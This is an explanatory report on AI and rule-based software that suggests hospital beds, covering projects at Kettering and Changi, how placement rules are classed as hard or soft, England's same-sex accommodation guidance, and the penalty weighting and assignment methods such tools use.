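# AI decision support for hospital bed allocation: ranked suggestions, overrides and what to do when no safe bed exists

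## How hospital beds are allocated and what the software does

Bed allocation means deciding which bed each arriving or moving patient in a hospital gets. Large hospitals give this job to a dedicated staff member or small team, referred to here as the "bed manager" because titles vary by country. Since at least the early 2010s, hospitals and their suppliers have built software that suggests beds. It uses the patient's needs and the state of the wards to produce a suggestion list, which ranks candidate beds for the bed manager to accept or reject. The software must satisfy hard constraints, such as a need for isolation or piped oxygen, but it can break soft constraints, such as a preference for a bed on the patient's own specialty ward, in exchange for a penalty.

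Few of these tools are publicly documented, and only one, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, has a detailed account of daily use by the hospital's own staff.

### The bed manager's shift

Most requests for a bed arrive at short notice. At Singapore General Hospital, about 70% of admissions come through the emergency department and 30% from planned procedures, according to *The middlemen for bed demand and supply* (2024), a Singapore Management University (SMU) summary of a teaching case. Patients already in the hospital add to the queue, because those in an assessment unit, where new arrivals stay while doctors work out what they need, must eventually move to an ordinary ward. The project team at Kettering General Hospital in England said in a presentation that this was one of the hard steps, especially for patients who needed a side room (a single room), according to the health technology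 news site HTN (2021).

To place a patient, a bed manager needs current information about both beds and patients. Accelerated Capability Environment's *Using AI to improve patient bed allocation decisions in hospital*, a British government case study on Kettering, lists the main items: which beds are free, which have oxygen or serve a special function such as intensive care, each patient's condition and gender, and when each occupied bed is due to empty. The last is always a guess, and much of the rest comes from other people. At Changi General Hospital, the bed managers are patient service associates who rely on guidance from clinical colleagues in the wards and the emergency department, as their team lead explains in the hospital's *Ensuring 24/7 care together*. The unit runs day and night, and in the hospital's *Keeping care in motion* the same team lead describes nights when several patients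 need urgent admission at once and her staff must weigh which cases are most critical against the beds they have. Oh, Ng and Zeng's *Developing and Evaluating an Automated Bed Assignment Algorithm in a Tertiary Hospital* (2023) reports that placing one patient by hand took three to five minutes there.

Averages hide how tight this gets. Singapore General filled 83% of its beds on average in 2021 and 2022, inside the health ministry's guideline of less than 85%. But few patients go home at weekends, so a typical Monday began at 97%, with about 43 empty beds for up to 250 requests during the day. More than 200 of those requests could depend on beds that still had somebody in them. (SMU gives two totals for the hospital, close to 1,500 beds and 1,939. The 43 empty beds fit the smaller one.)

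The 43 beds are not interchangeable either. Most of the hospital's wards are limited to one gender, one room size, one subsidy class and one clinical specialty, and a room may lack the equipment that a patient needs. At Changi, if a woman is in a shared room, men cannot use the other beds in that room. A patient who carries MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics, may take only a bed reserved for such patients or one in a general ward where staff group them together, away from uninfected patients and those with open wounds.

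Hospitals could in principle make more beds suitable for more patients, but they rarely share all beds between specialties. *Flexible bed allocations for hospital wards*, a modelling study, explains that full sharing is difficult to manage, limits specialisation and requires teams trained in many fields, and that some flexibility between related specialties is generally enough to absorb peaks in demand.

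As a hospital fills, the choice of suitable beds shrinks faster than the number of empty beds suggests. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 beds and only one in forty would suit a particular patient, perhaps because he needs a single room on a respiratory ward. At 80% occupancy, 200 beds are empty and about five should suit him. At 97%, 30 are empty and the expected number of suitable beds is below one. If empty beds were scattered at random, the chance that none suited him would be (39/40)^200, or less than 1%, at 80% occupancy and (39/40)^30, or about 47%, at 97%. Real vacancies cluster on particular wards and other patients compete for them, so these figures show only the general pattern. Andy Callow, then Kettering's chief digital information officer, described the same problem from experience. He told an audience, HTN reported, that at 80% occupancy there is plenty of scope to move people around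 until everyone is in the right place, and that this scope shrinks as the hospital fills.

When no suitable bed is free, the patient either waits or goes to a less suitable one. Boarding means keeping an admitted patient in the emergency department because no ward bed is ready. Patients at Singapore General Hospital board whenever discharges run later than admissions, and in January 2014 Changi General Hospital housed patients waiting for beds in a large air-conditioned tent, as The Star's *Hospitals facing bed shortage* (2014) reported. An outlier, also called an off-service placement, is a patient on a ward of another specialty. *A Data-Driven Hybrid Three-Stage Framework for Hospital Bed Allocation*, a study of a large Chinese hospital, links such placements to a risk of poorer care and a greater chance of infection.

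A bed manager can often reduce boarding by accepting more outliers, or the reverse. For example, a patient who moves immediately from the emergency department to the wrong ward is no longer boarding but is now an outlier. A tool that shortens the wait for a bed therefore does not necessarily improve placement, so any report of waiting times should also include a figure for outliers.

### Forecasts, status boards and placement tools

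Suppliers and hospitals use phrases such as "bed management" and "patient flow" for software that does quite different jobs.

Forecasting software estimates how many beds a hospital will need, or how many will come free. A tool from University College London and its partner hospital trust, UCLH, uses live data on patients in the emergency department to predict how many will need admission. It emails planners four times a day with a probability distribution for the number of beds needed in four and in eight hours, according to The Engineer's *AI tool predicts hospital bed demand*. NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, is developing a model to forecast discharges, which estimates whether a patient will leave within 24, 48 or 72 hours. Despite its name, the "bed scheduling tool" that the consultancy PA Consulting describes for Nottingham's hospitals forecasts bed use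 for the month ahead.

A status board shows the current state of each bed. *Streamlining inpatient admission at Singapore General Hospital*, an account by the supplier, Altera, reports that before the hospital had such a board, staff updated bed records by hand when they found time, and the bed management unit phoned wards to learn which beds were free. *Bed Management System*, from Singapore's public health technology agency, Synapxe, describes a system with dashboards and a mobile app that gives cleaners a list of beds to turn over. A status board can greatly reduce phone calls, but it leaves the choice of bed entirely to staff.

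A placement tool proposes a specific bed for each patient. It needs the board's current information, and it may also use a forecast to avoid filling a bed that a sicker patient will need in two hours. But a bed manager can't use a forecast of twelve admissions by evening to decide where to put a patient who has been waiting since noon. From here on, this report covers placement tools.

### The Kettering project

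The best-documented English attempt at a placement tool began when Kettering General Hospital asked for help from the NHS AI Lab, whose Skunkworks team lent short-term technical expertise to public health bodies. Callow had already asked for ideas on Twitter and concluded from the nine replies that no off-the-shelf product existed. The Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that matches public bodies with technology suppliers, heard five pitches, and Faculty, a British AI company, won the work. In September 2021 the partners said they were halfway through a 12-week project, but later accounts give its length as 14 weeks.

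NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* reports that Faculty's team received five years of admissions records and one to two years of patient-flow data, with reference numbers in place of names. The team used these to build a virtual hospital, a software model of some of Kettering's key wards, where it could test placements without affecting real patients. One component forecast how many patients with given characteristics would arrive, and another proposed beds. The team compared a "greedy" method, which picks the best bed at the moment of admission, with a tree search, which simulates possible arrivals over the next few hours. It also considered reinforcement learning but did not develop it. The team used the greedy method in the web interface because it needed the least computing power and its suggestions were easier to explain.

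From the start, the Kettering brief required the software to rank options, explain each recommendation and always leave the final choice to the human scheduler. Accelerated Capability Environment treats "explainability" and "human-in-the-loop" as one requirement, but they are separable, since software can explain a decision it makes alone or give a person a list of options without reasons.

One of its bed managers told the project, "I regularly hear that a bed is a bed and I know it's not," and asked for real-time data and an automatic risk assessment for each patient when ambulances cannot unload and the free beds are in the wrong place. That is a demanding request, because those are the hours when the fewest good suggestions exist. Faculty's interviews had already found that patients with more complex needs were harder to place, and that sometimes no bed met all the constraints.

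The proof of concept fell well short of that wish, for several reasons given in the project's own account. Kettering had no centralised patient-flow information, and the algorithm would have needed admission data from every specialty to give its best results. Patients' needs also combined in too many ways for a simple match. Staff would have to tell the software about added beds, a new layout or a winter influenza peak, and the prototype gave them little means of seeing what such changes would do. Experience at Singapore General suggests that keeping such software up to date is difficult in live use too. Its bed management system allocates by coded priorities, and during the COVID-19 pandemic admissions grew faster than the IT team could respond, according to SMU.

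The missing central data is a little puzzling because, a year before the project, Kettering had become the first hospital in the country to go live with a commercial bed board that drew real-time feeds from its administrative and clinical systems. Say (2020) reported in *Kettering hospital rolls out new clinical system software* that a roll-out to the whole hospital was under way. The published accounts do not establish why the data was missing. Perhaps the roll-out was incomplete, or the board held only the current state of each bed, without the history that an algorithm learns from.

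The Accelerated Capability Environment credits the tool with more efficient scheduling and fewer bed moves, "by considering patients now and in the future". NHS England lists similar gains as potential ones, and neither gives measurements from live wards. The tree search's strength was looking ahead, but the team left it out of the interface. Bed managers who tried the prototype could see forecast demand on the screen, but the suggestions came from a method that considers only the present.

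In 2021 the hospital hoped to use the product day to day alongside its other tools. In October 2023 the next steps towards live use were user testing; support for multiple admissions, transfers and discharges; a connection to the patient administration system; and coverage of all specialties, wards and bed types. The trade publication UKAuthority described this as "preparing to deploy".

No public evidence shows that the system was deployed. A version of NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* last edited in June 2025 still describes Kettering as about to bid for funding to develop it further. The Skunkworks programme closed to new projects at the end of 2022, according to NHS AI Lab Skunkworks, and NHS England lists "Bed Allocation" among its past projects for that year. An unpublicised local trial remains possible, but the public record shows only a proof of concept that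 ran on a virtual hospital. Kettering can therefore offer more lessons about design and data than about effects on patients.

### Other placement tools, and recent launches

Changi General Hospital has gone furthest in putting such a tool into practice. The tool has been in live use since September 2020 as a "Bed Suggestion" button in the hospital's existing bed management system, and staff approve or reject each proposed placement. Oh and colleagues, who work at the hospital, wrote the first version in Microsoft Excel. The tool scores possible placements against the hospital's own rules and contains no machine learning, so it is AI only in a broad sense. Relying on rules may well be an advantage where staff want to check a suggestion against a written policy.

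An early bed-assignment system installed at Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York periodically recommended matches between waiting patients and beds. Its developers called the cloud-based system a prototype. *Automated Bed Assignments in a Complex and Dynamic Hospital Environment* (2013) describes its mathematical optimisation model, which could pursue several goals at once and adapt to different hospitals' operating rules.

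Duke University Hospital in North Carolina uses a "Patient Placement Prioritizer" from GE HealthCare, an equipment and software company. GE HealthCare's *Expediting patient bed assignments* (2024) claims a 66% cut in the time from bed request to bed assignment, based on Duke's figures. A footnote gives the change as .8 in 2020 to .3 in each of the next three years, without a unit. This before-and-after comparison comes from the supplier, starts in the first year of the pandemic, and does not include a count of outliers. It is also unclear what the software shows staff. GE HealthCare describes matching patient needs with available resources, which suggests that the software recommends beds, but its name and the stated problem suggest that it ranks waiting patients and leaves staff to choose the bed.

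Two prominent products launched in 2026 are best classed as forecasting tools. GE HealthCare began work on new hospital operations software with Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems in Hawaii (GE HealthCare, 2025) and released it as CareIntellect for Operations in September 2026. According to Pennic (2026), it forecasts capacity and bottlenecks 72 hours ahead. The Greek business site ot.gr adds that one model predicts pressure on the hospital, a second re-estimates each patient's day of discharge every hour, and the application uses both to recommend actions. The site also notes that the savings quoted at the launch come from users of an older GE product. In January 2026 the American company Kontakt.io introduced a "Patient Flow Agent" that predicts bed availability and discharge timing and prompts staff to remove causes of discharge delays, according to *Kontakt.io Launches Patient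 Flow AI to Set a New Standard* (2026).

Neither company claims in these accounts that its new product picks a bed for a named patient. Two launches are too few to show what the whole market offers, and a hospital that built its own tool, as Changi did, might never issue a press release about it.

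## Deciding which rules may never be broken

Before software can suggest a bed, the hospital has to decide which placement rules are hard constraints and which are soft. For a single patient, the software leaves out any bed that would break a hard constraint and ranks a bed lower if it would break a soft one.

Hospitals also need a class of surge-only placements, which they forbid in normal conditions and permit once they have declared a set level of pressure. The hard constraints in force therefore change with the state of the hospital, and so does the supply of safe beds. A safe bed is one that meets every hard constraint in force for that patient, so it is permitted but not free of risk. A placement that breaks any of those constraints is a breach.

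Hard constraints limit what the software may suggest, but people can still do otherwise. *A hybrid tabu search algorithm for automatically assigning patients to beds* (Demeester, Souffriau and colleagues, 2010) lists some hard constraints that nobody can waive, such as the rule that two patients cannot have the same bed on the same night. Others, such as keeping men and women in separate rooms, are policies that staff sometimes break, and only these policies need to be classified as hard or soft.

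### How hospitals class the main rules

The table compares the rules in two published lists. Demeester and colleagues tested their method on generated data, though they interviewed experienced admission schedulers first. Changi General Hospital uses its list to place real patients.

| Rule | Demeester and colleagues | Changi |
|---|---|---|
| Infection isolation | Hard | Hard, with a list of acceptable beds |
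| Sex of the room | Hard | Hard |
| Oxygen, monitoring and other equipment | Hard if the treatment requires it, soft if doctors only recommend it | No separate rule |
| Specialty | Soft | Ranked, surge-only or prohibited, depending on the pair |
| Age | Hard | No separate rule |
| Staffing | Soft, as part of the choice of department | No separate rule |
| Patient's choice of room | Soft, though hard in some hospitals | Ranked, surge-only or prohibited, depending on the pair |

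Both lists treat infection isolation as a hard constraint. A bad placement mostly endangers other patients, who have no say in it. Hospitals differ over what counts as isolation. Demeester and colleagues require a single room, while Changi also accepts certain shared areas.

In both lists, matching patients to rooms designated for their sex is also a hard constraint, more to protect privacy and dignity than to reduce clinical risk. This matters when the only free bed that meets a patient's clinical needs is in a room for the other sex, and England has written exceptions for such cases.

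Equipment appears twice in the Demeester list, as a hard constraint and as a soft one, because a room property such as piped oxygen or telemetry (remote heart monitoring) is mandatory for some treatments and only advisable for others. The software therefore has to take whether a property is hard or soft from the clinician's request for each patient, since a single hospital-wide setting for oxygen would be wrong for some patients.

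Hospitals disagree most about the rules on specialty. Demeester and colleagues explain that a department usually has one major specialty and often some minor ones, for which it has trained some of its nurses and equipped some of its rooms. How well another ward suits a patient therefore depends on who works there, which varies between hospitals.

Age rules keep an elderly patient out of a children's department, to use the example Demeester and colleagues give. Changi has no separate age rule, but its geriatric medicine specialty partly serves the same purpose. A hospital that makes age a hard rule must decide how to handle borderline cases, such as a 16-year-old whom either a children's or an adult ward could look after.

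Neither list limits the number of patients per nurse. Demeester and colleagues say schedulers should ideally consider nurses' workload, but leave it out of their constraints. The tool at Changi reads the status of beds in service, so it would presumably exclude a bed that managers had closed for lack of nurses before applying any placement rule. It could still suggest an open bed on a ward where the nurses already have too many very sick patients, so a hospital that wants to prevent such placements has to write a rule against them.

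Some hospitals treat a patient's choice of room as a hard constraint, although it looks like the clearest case of a soft one. One reason is financial, since doctors in Belgium may charge a higher fee to patients who asked for a single room and got one. Demeester and colleagues point out that giving this preference too much weight can lead to transfers that treatment does not require. For example, if a patient who wanted a single room starts in a shared one, the hospital may move her mid-stay when a single room becomes free.

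### Rules that depend on the other patients

A rule that patients who need oxygen must have a bed that supplies it involves only one patient and one bed, so the software can check it against an equipment register. The answer stays the same until somebody alters the room. A rule that men and women may not share a room depends on who is already there, so each placement can change the answer for the next patient. If a woman takes the first bed in an empty four-bed room, men cannot use the other three until the room is empty again.

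When software makes several suggestions at once, each can follow such rules on its own but break them in combination. For example, the software might consider a man and a woman separately and propose the same empty room for both. A bed manager who accepts both suggestions would put a man and a woman in the same room. Changi's tool scores whole combinations of placements, which should prevent this within a single run. If the bed manager then rejects one suggestion and picks another bed by hand, a person or the software must check that choice against the placements already accepted.

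Rules about neighbours also require more data, because the software needs the sex and infection status of every patient in the room. A placement that met these rules can later break them without anyone moving. When a laboratory result shows that a patient carries a resistant bacterium, the bed he has slept in for two nights may no longer be safe for him or for the patients beside him.

### Changi's tables

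Oh and colleagues list six kinds of operating constraint. The severity of a patient's condition and the time spent waiting determine which patient the hospital places first. Infection, specialty, room class and gender determine which beds the patient may have.

Changi's infection rule for VRE, a gut bacterium resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin, is much easier to code than its rule for MRSA. A patient with VRE may take a bed designated for such patients or a single room in a general ward, and software can check both from the bed's description. The MRSA rule accepts a shared area only if the bed is "adequately distanced" from the patients whom the rule protects. To code this, a programmer needs a map of the ward and a definition of "adequately", either in metres or as a list of which beds are too close to each other.

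The MRSA rule also has gaps if it is read literally. It allows a bed in a general ward only where there are already other patients with MRSA, so staff could never start a new group. Unlike the VRE rule, it does not mention single rooms. Experienced staff would probably put an MRSA carrier in an empty single room anyway, but software that applied the rule literally would leave that room off the list. Hospitals should expect to find similar gaps whenever they turn a policy written for people into code.

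The specialty rules form a grid with nine specialties of patient down the side and nine specialties of bed across the top. Most of the 81 cells contain a priority from 1 (best) to 3. Gastroenterology, general medicine and respiratory medicine have identical entries throughout, so the grid shrinks to seven rows and seven columns without losing anything:

| Patient's specialty | Cardiovascular bed | Gastroenterology, general or respiratory bed | Orthopaedic bed | Surgical bed | Geriatric bed | Psychiatric bed | Rehabilitation bed |
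|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Gastroenterology, general or respiratory | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Orthopaedics | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| General surgery | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Geriatric medicine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Psychiatry | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| Rehabilitation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1 |

The dashes mark combinations without a priority, presumably the ones Changi prohibits at all times. If so, the hospital keeps geriatric, psychiatric and rehabilitation beds strictly for their own patients, but those patients may go elsewhere, such as a geriatric patient to a general medical bed. A hospital that codes specialty as a single "distance" between two wards, the same in both directions, cannot represent this one-way rule.

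The priorities in the grid also depend on local judgement. Changi gives a psychiatric patient in a medical bed the same priority as a cardiovascular patient in one. Another hospital might decide that some psychiatric patients need a ward designed to prevent self-harm, and make that a hard constraint for them.

Separately from its priority number, Changi marks each combination as always open, open only in a "bed-crunch" (a surge-only placement), or always prohibited. A bed-crunch begins when occupancy reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Oh and colleagues do not give its value.

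In a hypothetical 1,000-bed hospital, a male cardiovascular patient needs a bed, and the only free beds in rooms that take men are one surgical and one geriatric. The surgical bed is surge-only for this patient, so the software can suggest it only once occupancy reaches the hospital's 95% threshold. The software suggests neither bed when 949 beds are occupied but suggests the surgical bed when 950 are, although the patient's condition and the two beds open to men are the same. It does not suggest the geriatric bed in either case.

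On an ordinary day, a more suitable bed will probably come free soon, and the surgical ward may need its own bed for somebody coming out of theatre. When the hospital is very full, the wait for a better bed grows, and using the surgical bed becomes the lesser harm. The cutoff between the two still looks arbitrary for the patient who arrives one admission too early.

If occupancy hovers around a 95% threshold, the surgical bed may appear and disappear as an option several times in an afternoon. Ending a surge at a lower occupancy than the one that starts it would prevent this. A hospital may also cross its threshold routinely. Singapore General, which began a typical Monday 97% full, would declare a surge every week under a 95% rule, and its surge-only placements would become ordinary ones. Managers should therefore track how many hours a month the hospital spends above its threshold.

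Under Changi's table for classes of room, a patient who asks for class B1, an air-conditioned room with four beds, normally cannot go to class B2, which has natural ventilation and four to six beds. A footnote makes an exception for cardiovascular patients when the hospital runs short of B1 beds for them. To apply this exception, the software needs a separate count of B1 beds for cardiovascular patients and cannot rely on the hospital's overall occupancy.

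### England's same-sex rule and its exceptions

England's rule on same-sex accommodation may be broken only in a few circumstances that the guidance describes. NHS England issued new guidance on 15 October 2026, replacing its 2019 document. According to a lawyers' summary, The Legal 500's *NHS England Issues Guidance On Single And Same Sex Accommodation* (2026), men and women should not have to share sleeping areas, toilets or bathrooms, or walk through an area occupied by the other sex, other than a corridor, to reach a bathroom. A bay full of women can therefore break the rule if the only way to its bathroom is through a men's bay, so the software needs the floor plan as well as the list of patients.

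The same-sex accommodation rule covers inpatient wards in acute and community hospitals and mental health units. It does not cover emergency departments, adult critical care, or areas for treatment such as dialysis and radiotherapy. It also excludes children's units, unless a child or parent makes a reasonable request that the unit can meet. Clinical need comes first when it conflicts with the rule. NHS England adds that same-sex accommodation is not a valid reason to look after a patient in a corridor or similar area (a "temporary care space" in this report).

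A programmer could turn this into a sequence of conditions:

1. If the area is outside the rule, ignore sex.
2. If it is inside, offer the beds that keep the accommodation single-sex and meet the patient's clinical needs.
3. If there are none, show the beds in mixed accommodation that meet those needs, label them as exceptions and ask the bed manager to record a reason.
4. If the only alternative to a mixed room is a temporary care space, do not let the same-sex rule alone produce an empty list.

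Steps 3 and 4 depend on what other beds are free, so software that checks each bed separately and returns yes or no cannot apply them. The software has to search for a same-sex bed first and, if none is free, search again without that condition. The patient's record should not carry a permanent "clinical exception" flag, because the exception should lapse as soon as a suitable same-sex bed becomes free. NHS England expects staff to restore same-sex accommodation as soon as possible, and to tell the patients affected why they are sharing and how long it should last.

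NHS England uses the word "breach" more widely than this report does. LBC's *NHS rules trans patients must be placed on wards* quotes guidance that hospitals should now place trans patients according to biological sex. If staff depart from this because of clinical need, they must record the reason and report the placement nationally as a breach. The software would treat this as a permitted placement that staff must report.

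The new definition also affects data, because the previous guidance let hospitals place trans patients by the gender with which they identified. A tool that reads an old "gender" field may therefore apply the old rule without anyone noticing. Many of these placements will need individual judgement. The guidance allows alternatives such as a single room and says that no one should be left without a service they can use. NHS England's *Equality and Health Inequalities Impact Assessment (EHIA) template*, completed for this policy, warns that trans patients may face delays and a greater risk of corridor care if side rooms are not available. A tool that returned only "no bed" for such a patient would make those outcomes more likely.

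Mixed-sex placements are common enough to affect the design. In 2024, The Independent's *Patients will be able to request same sex wards* reported 44,000 breaches in a single year, or about 120 a day. Bed managers in England will therefore regularly have to decide whether to mix patients, whatever the software suggests. NHS England's *Mixed-sex accommodation* explains that the national count covers mixing in sleeping accommodation that hospitals could not justify, so the figure does not show how often a clinical exception applied.

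### Two ways to misclass a rule

A hospital that codes a preference as a hard rule, one that may never be broken, creates false shortages. Suppose four free beds meet every real safety rule for a patient, but the hospital has also made three preferences hard, each of which half the beds satisfy. If the preferences are independent, a given bed meets all three one time in eight. The chance that all four beds fail at least one preference is (7/8)^4, or about 59%, and the software would then report that no safe bed exists when there are four. The patient may board in the emergency department while a senior manager deals with a shortage caused by the software's settings.

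The opposite mistake is to attach a finite penalty to breaking a safety rule, because enough smaller benefits can then outweigh the rule. Demeester and colleagues, for instance, list the rule on the sex of the room as hard, but they give it a weight of 5 and give avoiding an unplanned transfer a weight of 11. A program that only added up these penalties would put men and women in the same room to avoid one transfer. The next section works through an example with numbers.

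Bed managers will notice sooner when a rule is wrongly made hard, because they can see an empty list on the screen and a free bed they would happily use. When other factors outweigh a safety rule that should have been hard, the suggestion looks like any other, and somebody under pressure may accept it. This is a reason to make a rule hard when its owner is unsure and a single bad night could cause serious harm. Not every rule should be hard, though, because a patient in a corridor is also at risk, and staff who see too many false shortages will probably stop believing the real ones.

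### A procedure for classing a rule

The hospital should first identify who owns the rule, meaning the person or body that can change it. For isolation this would normally be the infection control team, and for room charges a finance or operations manager. A body outside the hospital may decide the exceptions. Under Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Single Sex Accommodation Policy* (2022), written under the older national rules, the Integrated Care Board, which plans and pays for local health services, agreed any clinical exceptions. Ward managers and nurses in charge were responsible for keeping mixed placements to a minimum and reporting them. A supplier coding this rule would have needed to ask the board about exceptions, not just the ward managers.

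Next, the owner writes down the harm that the rule prevents, who would suffer it and how quickly. The answers largely determine the rule's class. If one night in the wrong bed could seriously injure the patient or a patient nearby, the rule should be hard. If the result is annoyance, lost income or a longer walk for a doctor, it should be soft. The surge-only class suits placements that cause real harm, but less than a long wait in a crowded emergency department would. If the owner cannot name any harm, the rule may be only a habit that the hospital could drop.

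The hospital should next agree the exceptions, before anyone needs one. Older Department of Health instructions on mixed-sex wards required hospitals to agree with the bodies that paid for care how to decide whether mixing was justified. The agreements had to cover most predictable situations, so that staff would not justify a placement on non-clinical grounds. Rules written for software must be just as detailed, because software cannot interpret a phrase such as "in exceptional circumstances". Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Same Sex (Gender) Accommodation Policy* (2025) has a section on exceptions and a separate escalation procedure for avoiding mixed-sex breaches in its critical care unit. The record for each hard constraint should also give the job title of the person who may waive it, if anyone may.

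Then the hospital should test the coded rules on past cases. Changi's team ran its prototype on 64 scenarios built from old data. Over nine meetings, bed management staff pointed out suggestions that differed from their practice and gave the correct placement. This is a good way to find preferences wrongly coded as hard rules and exceptions that staff know but nobody has written down. Because the test treats the staff's decisions as correct, it cannot show that current practice is safe. The owner of each safety rule should therefore review the results too.

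Each rule also needs a review date, and a temporary rule needs an end date. If nobody removes a rule that reserved a bay for influenza patients in January, the software will still be withholding those beds in May. A change in the law can also make a rule out of date between reviews. The Supreme Court ruled on the meaning of "sex" in equality law in April 2025, and the replacement for NHS England's *Delivering same-sex accommodation* (2019) appeared 18 months later. In the meantime, NHS England told hospitals that it was reviewing the old guidance and that they should keep reporting breaches. A hospital using such a tool during those months would have needed a named person to decide which definition the software should apply, and to change it when the new guidance came out.

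## Turning the rules into a ranked list

Once a hospital has classed its rules, software can build a suggestion list in two steps. It first removes every bed that would break a hard constraint for the patient. It then adds up the penalties for the soft constraints each remaining bed would break, and lists the beds from lowest total to highest.

*Continuous Automated Healthcare Enterprise Resource Assignment System and Method*, a patent application (Akbay, Bollapragada and colleagues, 2014), describes a tool that can work this way. An administrator marks each criterion, such as specialty or sex, as one the software must meet, should try to meet or may ignore. The software discards unsuitable beds before optimising, which also shortens the calculation.

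### Four beds for one patient

In an invented example, a woman with suspected influenza needs isolation and piped oxygen. Each hour of waiting adds 15 penalty points to a bed's total, and a surgical ward adds 30 because it is the wrong specialty. The hospital counts medical and respiratory wards as equally suitable for her. The table shows each bed's total with her two needs treated as soft constraints and then as hard constraints. As soft constraints, a lack of isolation adds 25 points and a lack of oxygen adds 60.

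| Bed | Both needs soft | Both needs hard |
|---|---|---|
| A: respiratory single room, free in 3 hours | 45 | 45 |
| B: shared respiratory bay for women, none of whom has influenza | 25 | Removed |
| C: surgical single room, free now | 30 | 30 |
| D: medical single room without piped oxygen | 60 | Removed |

With soft constraints, the order is B, C, A, D, so the top suggestion would expose a bay of uninfected women to influenza. This can happen even if nobody at the hospital decided that exposing them matters less than using a surgical ward, because the order follows from two numbers, 25 and 30, which different people may have set in different months. With hard constraints, B and D are excluded and the order is C, A.

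Raising the isolation penalty to 50 would give the order C, A, B, D. That looks better, but B would still be on the list and would return to the top if the totals for A and C both passed 50.

The order of C and A also depends on the penalties, which is reasonable here. Bed A ranks above C once its expected wait falls below two hours. A doctor who thinks the woman should wait longer than that for a respiratory ward can say so, and the hospital can change the threshold.

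There is no agreed way to set these numbers. Bertsimas and Pauphilet (2023), in *Hospital-Wide Inpatient Flow Optimization*, call choosing the exact penalty for an off-service placement an open challenge. They set theirs by talking to their partner hospital and repeatedly adjusting the model. It helps to present penalties to clinicians as trade-offs. Few people could say whether 30 is the right penalty for placing a patient on a surgical ward, but many would have a view on whether that placement is as bad as a two-hour wait.

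### Weights and strict priorities

Adding up penalties lets several minor faults outweigh a major one. The alternative is strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, in which the software compares beds on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break a tie.

Suppose a hospital has three goals with weights of 5, 3 and 3. One bed misses only the most important goal, for a penalty of 5. Another meets that goal but misses the other two, for a penalty of 6. The first bed ranks higher under a weighted sum because its penalty is lower, but the second ranks higher under strict priority because it meets the most important goal.

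Weights can sometimes give the same ranking as strict priority. If a bed can only meet or miss each of three goals, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always give the strict order for a single patient, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. This stops working when the software adds up penalties for many patients, because avoiding a penalty of 1 for each of five patients counts for more than avoiding a penalty of 4 for one patient.

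Mount Sinai's prototype used mixed-integer goal programming, according to *Automated Bed Assignments in a Complex and Dynamic Hospital Environment*. In goal programming, each goal has a target, and the software minimises how far a plan misses them. "Mixed-integer" means that some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, because a patient can't be split between beds.

Goal programming can use either weights or strict priorities. The patent application uses weights, and six of its eight inventors also wrote the Mount Sinai paper, so the prototype probably used weights too. In the patent's design, the administrator ranks the goals by priority and the software converts the ranking into weights. This could mislead an administrator, who might reasonably expect the top goal always to take precedence.

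Strict priority has a weakness too, because a trivial gain on a higher goal outranks a large gain on a lower one. If waiting time comes first, a bed on the wrong ward free at 14:00 ranks above a bed on the right ward free at 14:01. Grouping waits into bands, such as under one hour and one to three hours, mostly solves this, although two waits on either side of a boundary will still look more different than they are. A sensible compromise is to treat safety rules as hard constraints, put one or two goals in strict order and weight the rest.

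### The assignment problem in symbols

When several patients are waiting, the software has to solve an assignment problem. Let `x_ij` be 1 if patient i gets bed j and 0 if not, and let `y_i` be 1 if patient i gets no bed for now. The penalty for putting patient i in bed j is `c_ij`, and the penalty for leaving patient i without a bed is `u_i`.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minimise `Σ_i Σ_j c_ij x_ij + Σ_i u_i y_i` | Find the plan with the lowest total penalty over all patients |
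| `Σ_j x_ij + y_i = 1` for every patient i | Each patient gets exactly one bed or keeps waiting |
| `Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1` for every bed j | Each bed takes at most one patient |
| `x_ij = 0` for every forbidden pair | No patient gets a bed that breaks a hard constraint |
| `x_ij` and `y_i` are 0 or 1 | Nobody gets part of a bed |

Without the penalty for waiting, placing nobody would give the lowest total penalty, zero. Akbay and colleagues achieve the same effect with a benefit for each request the plan fills, which grows with the patient's wait. The benefit can also be larger for someone leaving intensive care, because the move frees a scarce bed for a sicker patient.

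Fixing forbidden pairs at zero works for any rule that involves only one patient and one bed, but a rule about two new patients, such as a man and a woman who must not share an empty room, needs an extra constraint. The software adds `x_ij + x_kl ≤ 1` for every man i, woman k and pair of beds j and l in the same room. If the plan puts the man in one of the beds, the sum is already 1 and the woman can't have the other.

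Standard methods solve the basic problem very quickly even for large hospitals, but they are not guaranteed to do so once the extra lines are added. Size also matters, because a hospital with 600 patients and 600 beds has 360,000 possible patient-bed pairs. Bertsimas and Pauphilet reduce this to about 18,000 by assigning patients to about 30 units instead of to individual beds. Somebody still has to choose the bed within each patient's unit.

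### Greedy and joint choice

A greedy method takes patients one at a time and gives each the best bed left, which can leave someone without a bed even when everyone could have been placed. Suppose patient 1 has a penalty of 10 in bed 1 and 20 in bed 2, while patient 2 has a penalty of 15 in bed 1 and cannot use bed 2, perhaps because it lacks oxygen. If patient 1 comes first, the greedy method gives him bed 1 and leaves no bed that patient 2 can use. A joint method considers both patients together and puts patient 1 in bed 2 and patient 2 in bed 1, for a total penalty of 35.

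The joint plan ranks above the greedy plan only if the penalty for leaving a patient without a bed is high enough. The greedy plan's placement penalties total just 10, so with a waiting penalty of 20 its total would be 30, and the software would select it and leave patient 2 waiting. With a waiting penalty of 65, the greedy plan's total is 75 and the joint plan is clearly better.

A greedy method can avoid this mistake by first placing the patients who have the fewest permitted beds. This change is simple, but it doesn't always find the best plan, and it can't help if patient 2 arrives an hour after patient 1 has gone to bed 1.

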